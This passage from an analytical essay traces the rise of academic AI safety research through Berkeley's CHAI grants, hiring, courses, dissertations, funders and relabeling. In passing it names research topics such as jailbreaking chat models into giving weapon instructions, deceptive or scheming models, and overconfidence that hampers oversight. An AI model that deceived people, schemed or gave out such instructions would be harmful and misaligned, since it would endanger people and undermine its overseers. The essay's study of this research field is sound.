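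*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. Safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 16% of the companies', with credit for each paper divided according to each institution's share of its authors. The paper's definition of safety and reliability is broader and includes research on bias. The universities wrote more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

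### Berkeley before and after ChatGPT

The University of California, Berkeley, had a safety center, several safety professors and large grants before ChatGPT came out, so it is not typical, but its records are better than most. Its computer scientists share a department with electrical engineers.

Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, the center Stuart Russell leads. Russell already had some money, including about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he would not have planned to announce a center without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon, so its grant arguably made the center possible at that time.

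The foundation said openly that it wanted to build a field. It expected CHAI to help researchers learn about safety and perhaps "consider focusing their careers on it". It was unsure this would work, and gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and its advisors would think reasonably well of it.

Later grants also paid for students and computing. One let Jacob Steinhardt fund students to work on robustness and on learning human values, according to *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019) by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. CHAI's renewal in January 2021 was more than twice as large as its first grant, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The newest of the four main grants pays for computing in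 Steinhardt's lab, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

| Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | Launching CHAI |
| December 2019 | $1,111,000 | Three years | Students in Steinhardt's group |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | CHAI's research and student training |
| May 2025 | $2,587,634 | Three years | Computing for Steinhardt's lab |

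These four grants total about $21.2 million, and nearly 90% of it dates from before ChatGPT's release. Good Ventures updated the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024, so some of that money may be newer. The list is incomplete. Steinhardt received another grant in March 2022, and Open Philanthropy later provided $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns.

The computing grant addresses academics' limited access to computing power. At the chip price assumed earlier, it would pay for about 39 powerful chips running around the clock for three years. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but much more than a student with a $7,000 annual budget can afford.

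The faculty has changed less than one might expect from the rise in conference papers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists five professors from the department. Three of them, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, were already part of the center's plans in 2016. Dragan now also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Emma Pierson and Serina Chang are newer, but neither is a professor of alignment. Pierson studies inequality and healthcare, and Chang works on public health and human behavior.

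UC Berkeley (2025) advertised up to seven tenure-track posts in the department, starting in July 2026. Berkeley recently announced three professors joining the department, who work on cryptography and private computing, energy-efficient electronics, and quantum circuits. There may be more hires from that search, possibly including a safety researcher, but there is no sign so far that the department used its openings to expand in safety.

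CHAI has been hiring for AI safety in a way that commits UC Berkeley to much less than tenure would. In February 2026, the university's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a one-year AI safety post at the center for $124,200 to $156,000. Such a post can end if the money runs out, while a tenured professor may shape what a department teaches and whom it admits for thirty years.

### Courses and dissertations

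Courses change faster than professors do. *AI Interpretability* is the schedule for a seminar that the statistician Will Fithian ran at UC Berkeley in early 2026. Students read about interpretability in both neuroscience and AI, and spent the last two weeks on when it works and what role it should have in reducing AI risk.

Other universities have started to offer safety courses, or at least to call them that. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) was an advanced seminar on safety and alignment, and Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) was a graduate course with a demanding mathematical prerequisite. UMass's *CS 690S* (2026) was about aligning agents with human values. A professor can start a seminar without a new hire and drop it the following year, so these courses are better evidence of interest among professors and students than of lasting change in a department.

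Dissertations would be the most direct evidence. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), which lists Berkeley doctorates from part of the year, has 48 different titles in electrical engineering and computer science. Only one, Alexander Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, mentions misalignment. Pan was in the first class of Buterin fellows, so the clearest safety dissertation on the list came from someone who had chosen the subject before ChatGPT was released.

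ETO, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, defines safety research more loosely, as any research on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. Judging by their titles, about seven more of the 48 dissertations could qualify, including Grace Luo's on interpreting and controlling generative models, Neelay Junnarkar's on the robustness of neural-network controllers and Eve Fleisig's on responsible language models. Safety therefore makes up about 2% of the list under the narrower definition and about 17% under ETO's.

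There is no comparable count for 2022, so these numbers can't show a trend. They also show little about students who chose safety because of ChatGPT, since most 2026 graduates will have enrolled before its release. The list omits people who leave for a company without finishing their PhDs, as Jenner and Treutlein, two of Pan's fellow award winners at Berkeley, seem to have done.

Graduates' own descriptions show a similar pattern. Berkeley's AI research lab introduced 37 of its new PhDs (BAIR, 2026), and only Niklas Lauffer named AI safety as a focus. He studied how agents behave around other agents, under Russell and another professor, and was going to Google DeepMind. Russell, who is known for his work on safety, also advised Hanlin Zhu, who worked on improving the reasoning of language models and was going to OpenAI. At least two of the 37 were becoming professors, one in human-AI design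 and the other in robotics.

At Berkeley, safety seems to have become established early and then stayed a minority subject. The department may well produce more safety research than it did in 2022, but its publicly visible appointments and doctorates don't show that it has reorganized around safety.

### Whether new students caused the rise

New students arrived too late to account for the jump in 2024. Papers for ICLR 2024 were due in late September 2023, when students who had applied just after ChatGPT's release had been enrolled for about a month. Few of them could have finished a safety paper in that time. They could have contributed much more in 2025 and 2026, when they were in their second and third years.

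The fellowships were also too small. The Future of Life Institute had appointed thirteen Buterin fellows by 2024. If each had five safety papers accepted that year, with no two fellows sharing a paper, they would account for 65 of the 370. Five is a generous assumption, since the institute appears in the acknowledgments of only eight papers in the conference dataset across all years, though the search will have missed some.

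OpenAI and the Cooperative AI Foundation named their first fellows too late to affect the 2024 figures much. MATS was the lead organization on 48 safety papers, the most of any on the list but only about 2% of the total.

A better explanation is that students who were already enrolled changed projects. About 626 of the safety papers in 2025 were due to the growth in safety's share of conference papers. If a different doctoral student led each one, those students would make up fewer than 4% of the nearly 17,000 computer science doctoral students in the Computing Research Association's survey, and the conferences also accept papers from countries the survey doesn't cover. So a small fraction of existing students could have produced the whole rise, and their dissertations might still be about something else.

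Enrollment dates would help separate the new cohort from earlier researchers. If most lead authors on 2026 safety papers began their doctorates after 2022, the new cohort matters a great deal; otherwise, it mainly joined a change that was already happening.

### Professors and funders

Students usually need an advisor's consent to change projects, so professors must have been part of the change, but that doesn't mean the famous converts were behind most of it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder on the dataset makers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the dataset makers could examine had such a link. They think they missed about a tenth of the links, but correcting for that would still leave more than four-fifths of those papers without one.

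The dataset's makers credit Mila, which Yoshua Bengio led, with 46 papers over the whole period, and say they assigned papers to it generously. Most of the growth seems to come from labs that aren't thought of as safety labs. The published papers don't show whether this work began with a student who wanted to study jailbreaks or a professor who suggested it.

The evidence that donors influenced research is stronger at Berkeley than in the wider field. At Berkeley, Open Philanthropy's money came years before the rise and paid for a center, CHAI, that probably wouldn't have opened in 2016 without it. Across the three conferences, 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total, credited Open Philanthropy. Ten credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder. Donors can also influence papers they don't pay for, for example by funding the training of someone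 who later becomes an advisor. But in 2022, six years after CHAI opened, safety papers were still only 1% of conference papers.

American donations also can't easily explain where the growth took place. Under its broad definition, ETO found that the number of safety articles with an American author grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number with a Chinese author grew by 365%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used an earlier edition of the data, ranked Tsinghua University fifth in the world, and the rest of the top ten were American institutions. Tsinghua is now second and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third, both ahead of Berkeley. Much of this research may have little to do with existential risk, but it shows that interest in safer AI systems can grow quickly without much help from Open Philanthropy.

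The US government also started funding safety under that name. The National Science Foundation launched its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Professors had to apply, wait for a decision and put students on the project before they could publish anything, so the program probably had little effect on the 2024 figures. It could have contributed to the later growth, and it may also have mattered to professors who wanted a safety grant from a source their departments already respected.

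### Companies and relabeling

The influence of companies fits the timing best, because they released the chat models that students began to test. They had also published methods for training models with human feedback, which academics could examine, criticize and improve. Alignment training is the second-largest topic in the conference dataset, and researchers can get a paper on a better training method through peer review without mentioning catastrophic risk.

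Hiring by companies is a weaker explanation. Companies do want people who can study what models do. Lauffer has a job at Google DeepMind, and Lisa Dunlap is going to Anthropic after a PhD on auditing generative models. But BAIR's other graduates were going to companies to work on robots, self-driving cars and faster language models, so a Berkeley student who wanted a good job in industry did not need to choose safety. Companies also hire supervisors away from universities, as Anthropic did with Bowman.

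Some companies now support safety teaching and research. UCSD's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its tool for adapting models. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) reports that the security firm Mace AI is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia for 2026–27, with an option to renew. The firm tests whether attackers can manipulate AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the student's subject. These contributions are too small and too recent to have caused the rise.

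Some of the growth is probably older research under a new name. Researchers were studying robustness and explainability long before ChatGPT, and under ETO's definition almost 12,000 articles with an American author already counted as safety research between 2019 and 2024. If even a small share of those authors began to describe their research as protection against misaligned or dangerous models, the conference dataset would show a large increase, because it relies on titles and abstracts.

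Faculty appointments are also hard to classify. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models represent concepts, became an assistant professor at Boston University in July 2026. *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* (John, 2026) describes her research as interpretability and doesn't mention safety. Someone counting safety professors could reasonably include her or leave her out.

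A change of label can also come with a change in the research. A student who used to alter photographs to fool an image classifier might now write prompts that get a chat model to explain how to make a weapon. The student's skills are the same and the mathematics may be similar, but the harm under study is very different, so it would be unfair to call this only relabeling.

Researchers could check whether the dataset's explainability class shrank as its safety class grew. They could also give readers descriptions of each paper's experiments, without the introduction or the word "safety", and ask them to classify the descriptions. Until someone does this, the eightfold rise in safety's share since 2022 is probably best treated as an upper estimate of how much the research itself changed.

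The growth most likely began when students and professors who already worked on machine learning took up safety problems, once companies had released models worth studying. By then, donors had funded some of the people who knew the subject. The new cohort has probably added to the growth since 2025 but can't have started it.

### Whether safety is displacing other research

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk, have skewed researchers' priorities toward the properties of models and away from harm to the people who use them. They say this outlook took hold in companies and then reached universities through centers such as CHAI.

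There is some evidence that universities and companies neglect certain areas of generative AI research. Only 6% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4% of the companies' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Just 16 academic papers covered behavioral problems such as persuasion and flattery. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed papers that use other terms, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

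They give less evidence for their explanation. They describe the history of ideas about existential risk but don't test whether donor-funded groups gave up other subjects or whether professors changed direction after contact with CHAI. Universities also devoted a smaller share of their papers to safety than companies did. Donors support research on every side of this dispute, and Strauss and colleagues thank the Omidyar Network and two other foundations for funding their study.

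The conference figures show no sign that safety is crowding out everything else. Accepted papers on other subjects rose from 4,950 in 2022 to 11,505 in 2025, or by more than nine for each additional safety paper. Research on fairness could still have declined within that total, but Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias had survived at universities while companies lost interest in it. One would expect the opposite if donors to universities were the main threat. CHAI's newer Berkeley affiliates include Pierson, who works on inequality.

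The worry that safety research displaces other topics is more convincing for doctoral places. American departments took fewer new computer science PhD students in 2025 than in 2021, even as safety research expanded. A professor with one place who gives it to someone interested in deceptive models can't also take an applicant who wants to study bias in medical triage. A grant for an additional student avoids that choice if the department will admit one more person.

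Open Philanthropy also wanted some researchers to change subject. In 2016 it hoped that CHAI would lead more people to work on safety "than otherwise would have". A professor who moves into safety has less time for earlier research, so the plan included displacing some other work. Whether that was a loss depends on what the professor gave up. Fewer papers that raise a benchmark score by half a percent would be easier to accept than fewer papers on discrimination.

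Researchers disagree about how much AI safety and AI ethics compete. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two largely parallel tracks, with safety researchers studying scheming and existential risk while ethics researchers study present harms and social bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, draw on 3,550 papers and argue that researchers should look for problems that both sides need to solve. Fleisig studies one such problem at Berkeley, the overconfidence of language models, which can mislead a patient today and would also make a more powerful system harder to oversee.
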